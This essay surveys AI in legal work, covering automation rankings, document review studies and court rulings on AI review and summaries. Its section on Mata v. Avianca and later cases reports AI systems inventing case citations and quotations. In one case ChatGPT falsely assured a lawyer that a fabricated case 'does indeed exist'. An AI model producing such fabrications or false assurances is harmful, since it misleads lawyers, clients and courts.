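# Automated and Human Judgment in Legal Work: From Document Review to Sentencing, Mediation and Negotiation

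## How legal tasks differ in the judgment they demand

Software has helped sort legal documents since the 1990s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also search case law, draft contracts and write arguments, and lawyers disagree about how much further machines can or should go. One view is that the more a task depends on relationships between people, on contestable values and on a named person who answers for the result, the less of it a machine can take over. On this view, document review, the work of finding the relevant papers in a large collection, is among the easiest legal tasks to automate, while sentencing, mediation and the negotiation of one-off deals are among the hardest.

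A small dispute can involve most of these tasks. Suppose a landlord sues a former tenant for three months' rent and the cost of a new floor. The tenant replies that she withheld the rent because the landlord never dealt with the damp, and that the floor was simply old. Her lease required her to leave the flat in "reasonable condition".

Somebody must first gather the emails, bank statements and photographs and pick out the ones that bear on the rent, the damp or the floor. Somebody reads the lease and looks up how the local courts treat tenants who withhold rent. The tenant's lawyer interviews her, estimates her chances, advises her, drafts a defence and sounds out the landlord about a deal. If the talks stall, the two sides may try a mediator, a neutral person who helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. If that fails, a judge decides who pays what. A computer can read the same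 few dozen emails at every stage, but what the person handling them has to contribute changes a good deal.

### Three kinds of judgment

Relational judgment is the judgment a person exercises within a relationship, for example in winning trust or sensing what a party will accept. The tenant's lawyer uses it to decide whether to press her about the missed payments now or wait until she is less embarrassed. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, mention lawyers who spend hours with a criminal defendant before he trusts them enough to tell the whole story, and lawyers who have to push a client to execute a will. The will is close to a pure case because the law may be plain, so that the only difficulty is getting a reluctant client to sign.

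Normative judgment concerns what a contested standard, such as fairness or reasonableness, requires in a particular case. A tenant exercises it when she considers whether scuffed floorboards still count as "reasonable condition", even if she has nobody to persuade and nothing to sign. Legislators deliberately use words like "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable", as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, to give courts discretion to fit the outcome to the case. The same paper argues that better document search will not solve the difficulty these words pose for a language model, because no reference text covers them in every context.

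Accountable judgment is judgment for which an identified person must answer legally or professionally. For example, a person who delivers a landlord's claim to a tenant's door may have to sign a statement confirming the delivery. This takes hardly any judgment, and an electronic log might record the delivery more exactly. But a signed statement, unlike a log, exposes someone to a penalty if it is false.

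Most legal tasks mix the three. A judge who puts a price on the floor interprets a vague standard and is also accountable for the ruling. A mediator works mainly on the relationship between two angry people but also needs some sense of what each will consider fair.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart called the difficulty with words like "reasonable" open texture, meaning that a legal rule stated in general language leaves its application to some cases unsettled. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on law that computers can formally verify, returns to this example. Cars fall in the rule's "core of settled meaning", while toy cars, bicycles and a tank set up as a war memorial fall in what Hart called its penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule applies. Deciding whether the ban covers the tank requires a judgment about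 the ban's purpose, which measuring the tank can't provide.

Researchers can measure some effects of open texture. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges in passages from French civil judgments were applying a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legally trained annotators labelled 1,015 pairs of passage and article and agreed on only 66.6% of them. A third annotator settled the other 339. When the team tested AI models, two thirds of the best system's false positives were pairs on which the first two annotators had disagreed.

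That concentration is milder than it sounds, because a false alarm can only occur on a pair whose final label was "no", and by the paper's figures about 56% of those pairs were disputed. The researchers had also kept only pairs that an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, had marked "yes", which filled the sample with hard cases. Still, the pattern held for all ten models they evaluated. It matters for more than accuracy, because where two trained lawyers disagreed, the answer key was itself a third lawyer's judgment.

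### Performance, checking and authority

People arguing about whether a machine "can do" a legal task often conflate three questions: whether it performs the task well, whether anyone can check that it did, and whether it is permitted to make the decision. The answers can differ for the same task.

The evidence shows that AI systems can do some legal work and are improving fast. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that scores on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test from the legal-AI company Harvey, rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. It also finds that systems do well on individual legal tasks but do not yet reliably finish demanding work with many steps. Their ability is also partial in judicial work. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tested language models on 74 questions from recent Brazilian examinations for prospective judges, with other language models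 grading the answers. The best models earned less than 70% of the available marks, which is well short of mastery but far above the zero one would expect if machines could not do any of the work of judging.

Whether a user can check a legal AI tool's answer depends on who the user is. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts uses of legal AI by user (judge, lawyer or member of the public) and by purpose (a task such as research, or a judgment such as who is liable). It compares legal advice with a list of the best restaurants in town, which a user can test against experience. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether she may withhold rent has no such test, and she may learn that the answer was wrong only when she loses in court. Her lawyer could look it up, but lawyers do not always check, as the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) showed.

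Authority is also a separate matter. Even if a program could forecast the judge's ruling on the floor perfectly, the forecast would not oblige anyone to pay. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) makes this separation in its rating scheme. Two language models rated 18,796 descriptions of work tasks, from all kinds of occupations, for how much an AI agent could carry out. The models were told to rate technical feasibility and ignore the law. They then flagged barriers separately, including accountability (a law, licence or liability requires a human to perform or sign) and trust (the task depends on in-person trust, care or persuasion).

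Language models flagged accountability as a barrier for 44.8% of professionals' task weight and trust for 50.2%, using a measure that counts important and frequent tasks more heavily. These opinions concern work in general and do not show how often a barrier stops anyone in a law office, but they suggest that limits on AI's ability are only part of the reason people still do professional work. Restrictions on who may practise law are another reason. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that these rules may prevent consumers from using AI capabilities that already exist.

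### Ordering the tasks: from billing records to evaluation

In 2017, before today's language models existed, the law professor Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy ranked legal tasks by how hard they were to automate. They wanted to test newspaper claims that software would soon replace large numbers of lawyers. Nobody making those claims had shown how lawyers spent their time, so Remus and Levy obtained invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. They grouped 114 billing codes into 13 categories and ordered the categories by difficulty of automation. They also used their own judgment to estimate how much the technology of the day would reduce lawyers' hours in each category.

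| Task, from easiest to hardest to automate | Share of billed hours, firms with over 1,000 lawyers | Expected effect on lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Document management | 0.4% | Light |
| Case administration and management | 3.7% | Moderate |
| Document review | 4.1% | Strong |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | Moderate |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | Moderate |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | Light |
| Legal research | 0.5% | Moderate |
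| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | Moderate |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | Light |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | Light |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | Light |
| Other communications and interactions | 8.8% | Light |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | Light |

Remus and Levy reasoned that a computer can automate a task only if someone can model the lawyer's handling of information as a set of instructions. Programmers may write the instructions by hand, or software may estimate them from past examples. Document review suits the second method because a lawyer can label a sample of documents as responsive or not, and the software can fit a statistical model to the labels. Negotiation and client interviews suit neither method because they consist of replies to unexpected remarks. They called this unstructured human interaction, and most tasks in the bottom half of their list depend on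 it.

They assumed that automation would remove 85% of lawyers' hours on tasks where its effect was strong, 19% where it was moderate and 5% where it was light. If the largest firms had adopted the technology all at once, their lawyers' hours would have fallen by about 13%. The total was low because lawyers spent so little time on document review, the only task where the effect was strong.

Their figures also suggest that work that is hard to automate does not always require an expert. Fact investigation was hard to automate because it involves conversation, but lawyers at every level of a firm have conversations, and a beginner can talk to a witness. It took up 13.9% of the hours of associates in their first two years and only 6.7% of partners' hours.

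The billing data are rough. Lawyers choose their own codes, and one interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for research, so firms may book those hours under another heading. That makes the 0.5% for legal research hard to believe. The invoices also leave out solo practitioners, some 40% of American lawyers, and the contract lawyers who already did much of the document review. The ranking is also out of date, because it depends on how hard tasks are to automate, and that has changed. Remus and Levy were looking roughly a decade ahead from the software of 2017, and they expected automation to make little difference to legal writing, which language models now produce in seconds.

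In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) shifted the focus from automating legal tasks to evaluating how AI is used for them. They divided legal uses of AI into information processing, such as summarising or searching documents; tasks that involve creativity, reasoning or judgment, such as preparing a court filing or mediating; and predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. For each use, they asked whether there is a clear correct answer and whether the system can observe all the information that matters.

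Sorting requests for legal help by area of law usually has a clear correct answer and relies on observable information, so lawyers can label the same requests and anyone can compare the results. A court filing has no single correct version, because competent lawyers would choose different strategies. Prediction depends on information that can't be observed, since no file contains a defendant's intentions or what will happen to him next year. These differences led Kapoor and colleagues to their main claim, that the uses of AI that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate and so the most likely to be exaggerated. An excellent bar exam score, for instance, is weak evidence that a system would help a client, since lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions.

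Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court rulings. Only 12 of them (7%) actually did so. Many of the others had given the software the text of the final judgment, including the verdict.

Their categories do not match the gradient neatly. Spotting errors in legal documents takes some reasoning, yet it is easy to evaluate. The U.S. Social Security Administration uses a simple program to flag benefit denials in which the adjudicator failed to address one of the applicant's medical claims, and the program needs only the claim and the decision. Even information processing can be contested, since parties go to court over how much of a document to black out. Mediation and drafting a brief share a category, although mediation depends far more on the people in the room. Tasks can therefore rank very differently by ease of evaluation than by the relational judgment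 they require.

### Li's five characteristics

The fullest statement of the gradient is recent. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that the important boundary for AI runs through work that people already do entirely on computers. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that comes from experience and resists being written down. Xiang Li, of Massachusetts General Hospital, names five characteristics that make a digital task resist automation, and for each gives an example meant to show that it can occur without the other four:

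- **Consequential irreversibility**: nobody can undo the results. One keystroke executes a $500 million trade.
- **Relational irreducibility**: the difficulty lies in trust, persuasion and saving face between people. A leadership team has to agree on its organisation's culture.
- **Normative open texture**: a vague or contested norm does not settle its own application. A grant holder wonders whether a project has made "reasonable progress".
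- **Adversarial co-evolution**: opponents adapt to whatever the system does. Spammers on a hobby forum learn to evade each new filter.
- **Accountability anchoring**: a specific person must bear responsibility. Someone signs a routine tax return under penalty of perjury.

The relational, normative and accountable characteristics correspond to the three kinds of judgment in the landlord's dispute. Irreversibility and adversaries are features of the situation that make the consequences of bad judgment worse.

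Li's shortest test for whether a task should be given to AI comes from the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, who distinguished missing information from conflicting interpretations of the same information. If a landlord and tenant disagree about whether the tenant paid rent in March, a bank statement can settle the question, and software can find it. If they agree on every fact about the floor but disagree about whether it is in "reasonable condition", more documents will not help. Li holds that AI can handle missing information but that only people can resolve conflicting interpretations.

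Li uses these tools to classify eight legal tasks. A task is "AI-native" if AI performs it reliably or eventually will, and "resistant" if it is digital but cannot be reliably automated.

| Legal task | Li's placement | Dominant characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| E-discovery and document review | AI-native | None |
| Standard contract analysis | Between the two | None |
| Legal research | Between the two | Accountability |
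| Regulatory interpretation | Resistant | Normative, accountability |
| Sentencing and bail decisions | Resistant | Normative, irreversibility, accountability |
| Trial strategy and litigation | Resistant | Relational, adversarial |
| Bespoke contract negotiation | Resistant | Relational, normative |
| Mediation of complex disputes | Resistant | Relational, normative, irreversibility |

Li argued for these placements from social theory and well-known cases, but did not measure them. No panel of lawyers rated the tasks, and no experiment compared people with machines. One of the cases is the dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

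Some of Li's placements are debatable. Li marks no adversarial element in document review, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the requesting side wants the search to find more documents and the producing side wants it to find fewer, so they fight over how to evaluate the software. In a more detailed chart, Li also leaves the relational column blank for sentencing. A judge might disagree, since sentencing can involve deciding whether a defendant's remorse is real.

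The theory also contains a tension. Li describes a "sharp gradient" in law from processing documents to judicial reasoning, but says elsewhere that tasks that resist automation rely on a different kind of knowledge from the kind machines handle, and that formalising this knowledge destroys it. If so, legal tasks fall into two groups with some mixed cases between them, and a step along the list need not mean a little less automation. The resulting practical advice, that people should lead resistant tasks and not merely review a machine's output, depends more on the difference in kind than on the gradient.

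Measurements bear on the theory only indirectly. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 413 research questions about U.S. law. The strongest model answered 42.9% fully correctly, and scores were lower on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities. This partly fits Li's contrast, but experts wrote a reference answer for every question, so a good lawyer could resolve these conflicts. The results show that conflict makes the work harder for a machine, but they don't establish that a machine can't do it.

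Li makes the stronger claim that the resistant category is permanent because its five characteristics belong to human institutions, not to current software. *Closing the Loop* gives a reason to doubt that open texture rules out formal methods. Even a constitutional balancing test has parts that a computer can verify, such as whether the argument discusses every affected right and whether each step follows from the last. A program could likewise confirm that the judge considered the age of the floor and the length of the tenancy before ruling, but not that she gave each its proper weight. This reasoning therefore shrinks the resistant part of the task without removing it.

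Legal experts differ on which tasks should be left to humans. In the interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), participants reserved strategic and relational work for humans, and one considered setting goals and weighing a client's priorities to be core legal functions unsuited to automation. A few said they would not rule out AI for any task, provided that a person set the context and oversaw the result.

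Li's claim of permanence also applies only to the category as a whole, which lasts as long as societies have contested norms, personal relationships and a demand that someone answer for decisions. Hardly anyone expects these to end, but particular tasks can still leave the category. Li's example is simple tax preparation, which software now largely does, although a person still signs the return.

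## Document review in litigation

Li considers document review one of the more automatable legal tasks, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, treats it as the one narrow field with enough evidence to support lawyers' legal duties.

In American civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers call this process discovery, and they call a document responsive if it falls within the other side's request. A landlord and tenant might exchange a few dozen emails, but a company may have to search all the messages in twenty employees' mailboxes, including newsletters and lunch plans, and then withhold anything the law lets it keep confidential.

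Law firms have usually had junior or contract lawyers do the first reading and code each document as responsive or not. This is slow. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a review in which 24 people spent about 1,123 hours on some 45,000 documents. At that pace a million documents would take around 25,000 hours. Keyword searches reduce the number of documents to read, but a search for "damp" misses a tenant's complaint about "the smell in the back bedroom".

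### Learning from examples, following instructions

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that learns from lawyers' coding of sample documents and ranks or classifies the rest. The Australian law firm MinterEllison describes the early version in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*. Senior lawyers coded a sample called the seed set, and the software fitted a statistical model to their decisions and used it to score every remaining document. Reviewers then read the documents the model predicted to be responsive.

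Continuous active learning, now the standard form, keeps training the model during the review. Reviewers code a batch of highly ranked documents, and the software uses their decisions to update the model and reorder the unread documents. If a lawyer in a price-fixing case marks an email about a golf weekend as responsive, more emails about golf may turn up in the next batch.

Eventually the batches contain few responsive documents, and someone has to decide when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) distinguishes rules of thumb, which rely on general patterns in the results so far, from certification rules, which offer a formal statistical guarantee. Most stopping rules had no valid guarantee when Lewis, Yang and Frieder proposed some that did in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). They also found that reading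 past the target wastes a lot of money, so paying for a larger sample to know when to stop almost always lowers the total cost.

Finally, a lawyer reads a random sample of the documents the team has set aside. If very few are responsive, the team treats the review as adequate.

A language model doesn't need a seed set. A lawyer writes down what makes a document responsive, and the software gives the model these criteria along with the text of each document. Relativity aiR for Review, a widely used tool, returns a recommendation, the passages it is based on and a short rationale. Lawyers compare the recommendations with their own coding of a sample, revise the criteria where the two differ, and run the tool on the whole collection. Law firms already write such criteria for their human reviewers in a document called a review protocol. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study to give such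 a protocol to language models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, in a live legal matter.

TAR can learn a reviewer's errors, while a language model can apply one badly worded criterion to every document in the collection.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are responsive, and a tool flags 12,000.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
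| Flagged | 4,250 | 7,750 | 12,000 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 87,250 | 88,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of responsive documents that the tool finds, here 4,250 of 5,000, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are responsive, 4,250 of 12,000, or about 35%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, 750 of 88,000, or about 0.85%.

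Low elusion can be misleading when responsive documents are rare. If only 5% of documents are responsive, a tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion of just 5%, but its recall would be zero. Flagging more documents usually raises recall but lowers precision.

In a real case, lawyers don't know that 5,000 documents are responsive, so they have to estimate recall from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about 50 responsive ones, and a recall estimate based on 50 documents can easily be off by ten percentage points either way.

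### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Schulte*

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR). He accepted it for suitable large cases if the lawyers followed a reasonable process with quality control. In later opinions up to 2016, Peck treated TAR as routine and let the party producing the documents choose the method, according to *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

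*Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reported at the start of 2026 that no authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding responsiveness. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler came close to doing so on June 30, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.* The plaintiffs, who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service, accuse the company of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn had disclosed that it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and run aiR on the remaining 204,444 documents. The tool would make the final decision on responsiveness, and people would check samples from each category.

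The plaintiffs wanted Beeler to forbid this pre-culling, arguing that the search strings might remove responsive documents before aiR could process them. She refused because the plaintiffs had not shown a fault in any of the strings. She also weighed the burden on LinkedIn, since the files of just two of the 19 employees came to about 800 gigabytes. But she ordered the parties to discuss the strings.

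They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool's predictions. Beeler denied this request too. She held that the existing discovery order required LinkedIn only to disclose its use of TAR, and that aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Courts dislike "discovery on discovery", or inquiries into how an opponent searched its files. In the passages that appear in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), Beeler required a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced, and she did not count the size of the document population as one.

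In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) and his law-firm colleague Reema Holz describe *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness calls. But they acknowledge that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. Beeler therefore had no dispute about it to resolve, and her order does not bind other courts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had been more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, it neither required nor banned AI review, and it envisaged AI supplementing human reviewers under rigorous checks.

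Under *Schulte*, the requesting plaintiffs must find a specific gap before they can see an estimate of elusion, but only LinkedIn holds the documents needed to make one. *Old Rules, New Tools* (WilmerHale, 2026) advises parties who want such figures to require them in the discovery protocol at the start. Otherwise, the requesting side may never learn how accurate the review was, even if a machine made the final decisions.

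### Generative AI against a review team

The 1,123-hour review was one half of an experiment that Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. The experiment used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers. The researchers made the task hard by counting a document as responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A memo that merely discussed opioid sales did not count.

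Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes two workflows. One used aiR, and the other used Relativity's older active-learning software with 24 reviewers from Cimplifi, an e-discovery company, who did not know they were part of a study. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and marked 73 as responsive. Measured against the expert's coding, the results were as follows:

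| Workflow | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) | Elusion | Lawyers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% (77.9–94.2) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0) | 1% | 18 hours |
| Active learning with 24 reviewers | 64.4% (52.3–75.3) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4) | 3% | 1,123 hours |

The large difference in hours somewhat overstates aiR's advantage. Judging by the sample, aiR flagged about 10,000 documents, of which the expert would have considered about 7,000 not responsive. If lawyers have to read the flagged documents before handing them over, they will need far more than 18 hours.

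The review team's quality check had put its recall at 100%. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron explains how a standard, court-accepted check could be so wrong. When a reviewer codes a responsive document as non-responsive, the document drops out of the production and the software is trained on the mistake. The check cannot detect such mistakes. If LinkedIn's checks also could not detect similar mistakes, its opponents might have learned less than they hoped from the metrics they were refused.

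Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the same data and objected that Keeling's team had compared two different tasks. In the active-learning workflow, a document went into the production only if the software found it and a reviewer agreed, whereas the aiR workflow did not require a reviewer to agree.

Cormack and Grossman tested active learning and aiR on the same task. When reviewers made the final decision, recall was 64% with active learning and 59.5% with aiR. When the software made the final decision, recall was 97.2% with active learning and 88% with aiR. Reviewers using active learning, the older tool, had thus seen nearly all the responsive documents but rejected about a third of them.

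The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the software had queued 34,409 documents, three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that a review on that scale would probably cost too much. Their cheaper alternative, S-CAL, learns from a fixed sample of documents, here 2,000 that the reviewers had coded. It roughly matched aiR and, once the documents were in numerical form, ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. It also lets lawyers choose the balance of recall and precision, whereas aiR offered only two workable settings. But aiR's stricter setting scored higher than S-CAL on one measure of agreement with the expert, 0.42 to 0.36.

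Both sides have an interest in the results. Relativity sells aiR, hosts Keeling's account and, in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, promotes the experiment as independent. Keeling, Relativity and Cimplifi do not say in these accounts who paid for the experiment. Cormack and Grossman do not name a funder either, and they invented the continuous-learning methods that perform well in their paper.

A firm choosing between the two workflows as Redgrave ran them would still have found more of the expert's documents with aiR, and much faster. The reanalysis casts doubt on the explanation, since most of the gap came from the reviewers, and an older kind of software could do about as well without them. The comparison also covered only one case with one set of prompts, and the opioid litigation is so famous that the results may not carry over to disputes nobody has written about.

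Keeling and other colleagues had earlier tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. Measured against the human reviewers' coding, it achieved 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. It was less consistent at sorting documents by issue, where accuracy often depended on the issue's nuances.

Keeling attributes the much lower precision in the opioid study to the scarcity of responsive documents, which made up about 7% of the collection. Scarcity makes precision harder to achieve, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cormack and Grossman cite 2009 tests in which TAR reached precision between 67% and 88% even though no more than 1.5% of the documents were responsive. The vague legal standard in the opioid study may have mattered more.

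### Where judgment remains

Someone has to decide what "reckless disregard" covers before a tool can look for it. In the opioid study, the Redgrave lawyers decided this when they wrote the prompts. The prompts remain confidential, so outsiders cannot examine how the lawyers turned federal rules into instructions.

Competent people apply even the same standard differently. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one reviewer calls responsive. The overlap between the expert and the review team was 0.32. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35. When a state archivist coded the same documents on two occasions, the overlap between his own judgments was only 0.60 to 0.81. Recall of 88% therefore means finding 88% of the documents that one expert called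 responsive on one occasion.

Keeling's team later showed the expert in the opioid study aiR's reasoning on 151 documents that he had coded non-responsive but aiR had flagged. He changed ten to responsive and, Cameron reports, six more to borderline. Keeling takes this as evidence that the tool can catch an expert's oversights. Cameron sees automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The experiment can't show which of them is right, because no second expert judged the changed answers and nobody tested whether aiR's reasoning could lead the expert to abandon a correct "responsive". He did stand by about nine in ten of his decisions, so he rarely deferred to the tool.

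Privilege generally lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyer about legal advice. But a company's lawyer also gives business advice, and copying an outsider into an email can forfeit the protection, so whether a message is privileged often depends on who the people were and what they were doing. Software can also predict which documents are privileged. *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a guide from Arnold & Porter, a law firm that handles such reviews, compares generative AI, which gives detailed reasons for each document, with simpler classifiers that may cost less. The firm expects the supervising lawyer to understand how the tool works and where it fails.

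Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign discovery responses, and the signature certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports them. The rule has never required anyone to read every document. ComplexDiscovery argues that if a language model reviews the documents, the reasonable inquiry consists of designing the prompts, sampling the results and keeping records, and that a lawyer who can't explain those choices will struggle to defend the signature.

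So document review involves both normative and accountable judgment, although Li's table lists neither. It can still be automated, largely because each document gets a yes or a no. A lawyer can check a few hundred answers, estimate the error rate for the rest and sign off on that basis, even if another lawyer would have drawn the line elsewhere. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on how easily people can evaluate a task.

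### Summaries before the Australian courts

*From Process to Evidence* gives several reasons why a summary of the same documents is harder to evaluate. Checking generated text can take as much work as writing it. Each text is also unique, so nobody can run repeated trials against a fixed answer. And error rates don't always reflect how serious an error is, since one fabricated citation in a court filing can do more harm than a few missed documents.

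Australian judges have nevertheless encouraged lawyers to consider AI for such work. In *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd*, restaurant managers claim they were not paid for work before and after their shifts. The evidence is spread across rosters, clock-in data and pay records, and lawyers told the court that assembling such records in earlier cases had involved "vast" expenditure. On August 25, 2026, Justice Michael Lee ordered the parties to confer, with expert help, on whether AI could analyse the pay data and prepare chronologies and summaries for mediation and trial. They had to propose a protocol by November 6.

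In *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)*, Lee (2026) did not order the parties to use AI or choose a tool. He wrote that any process must let people trace its output to the original records and test and correct it, must protect confidential material, and must remain under human supervision. He wanted technology to do "work which does not itself require human judgment" and ruled out entrusting a machine with any substantive part of deciding the case. In practice, it may be hard to tell which work requires judgment. One issue for trial is whether McDonald's had a system that led managers to work unpaid hours, and a summary that leaves out a few odd clock-in times could affect the answer.

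A month later the same court dealt with errors in AI summaries. In *Jahani v Qiu*, a dispute over property buyers' deposits, the plaintiffs used generative AI to extract information from more than 7,500 documents for summaries they planned to rely on at trial. Their solicitors reviewed and corrected the output by hand. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* that the defendants spot-checked it and still found errors, which the plaintiffs admitted but called immaterial. The defendants said they had too little time to check the rest before trial, and the court moved the start from September 28, 2026 to February 1, 2027.

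Justice Cheeseman ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs wasted by the delay. She mainly blamed how they had run the exercise, particularly their late disclosure of its growing scale, and did not penalise them for using AI. She also rejected the argument that the court's practice note on generative AI gave a separate ground for costs. She suggested that the defendants could use similar technology to speed up their own review if they verified the results against the source documents.

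## Legal research and citation

The summaries in *Jahani v Qiu* condensed thousands of documents, and careful people can disagree about what such summaries should include. There is less room to disagree about a citation, because the case either exists or doesn't, and it starts on a particular page of a particular volume. If requiring little discretion made a task safe to automate, citation should be one of the safest legal tasks to automate.

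### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing decisions that supposedly showed that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Steven Schwartz wrote the response, using ChatGPT for the research. He could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it only for style.

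Avianca's lawyers and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find most of the cases, and Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also produced. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over a man's death turns without explanation into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25.

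Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He penalised the lawyers for bad faith because they stood by the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned them, and made misleading statements about what they had done. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

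### How a false citation arises

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Citations follow a rigid pattern (two parties, a volume, an abbreviated series title, a page, a court, a year), so a model learns it easily. For a famous case, the most likely numbers are usually the right ones because the training text repeats them often. For an obscure case, or one that never existed, some numbers are still more likely than others, and the model produces them just as fluently. This process does not include checking an index of cases. *Varghese* included the names of real judges, and a docket number and page reference that belong to other cases.

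Schwartz's prompts made the problem worse. He first told ChatGPT to "argue" that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and later typed "show me more cases". Requests like these can lead ChatGPT to produce supporting text whether or not any court has agreed. When he then asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist". It generated that answer by the same kind of prediction as the citation, so the answer could not confirm that the case existed.

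Many legal research products now add retrieval, in which the software searches a database of cases and asks the model to answer from the passages it finds. The software can also check each citation against the database and flag any that has no match. This largely solves the problem of citations to cases that do not exist, but the search may still return the wrong case, or the model may misdescribe the right one. A speaker quoted by the ABA Journal warned that a tool might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso.

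The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi dealt with these subtler errors in February 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations in one reply brief, nearly all attributed to real decisions. The brief also included a false claim that an earlier court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. Anyone who looked up a citation would usually have found a real case, and would have had to read it to find the error.

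Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to the check that catches it. A free lookup exposes an invented case, and a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision, exposes one that a higher court has overturned. Other mistakes take more than a clerical check to catch. Noticing that a real case does not support the point requires careful reading, and it takes a lawyer who knows the client to notice that a brief has given up an argument it should have kept.

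### Counting the errors

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinations, false material that a model presents as fact. The database contained 2,334 decisions on November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin lists a judge as well as a lawyer in one California case.

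The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but the quarterly figures no longer support that.

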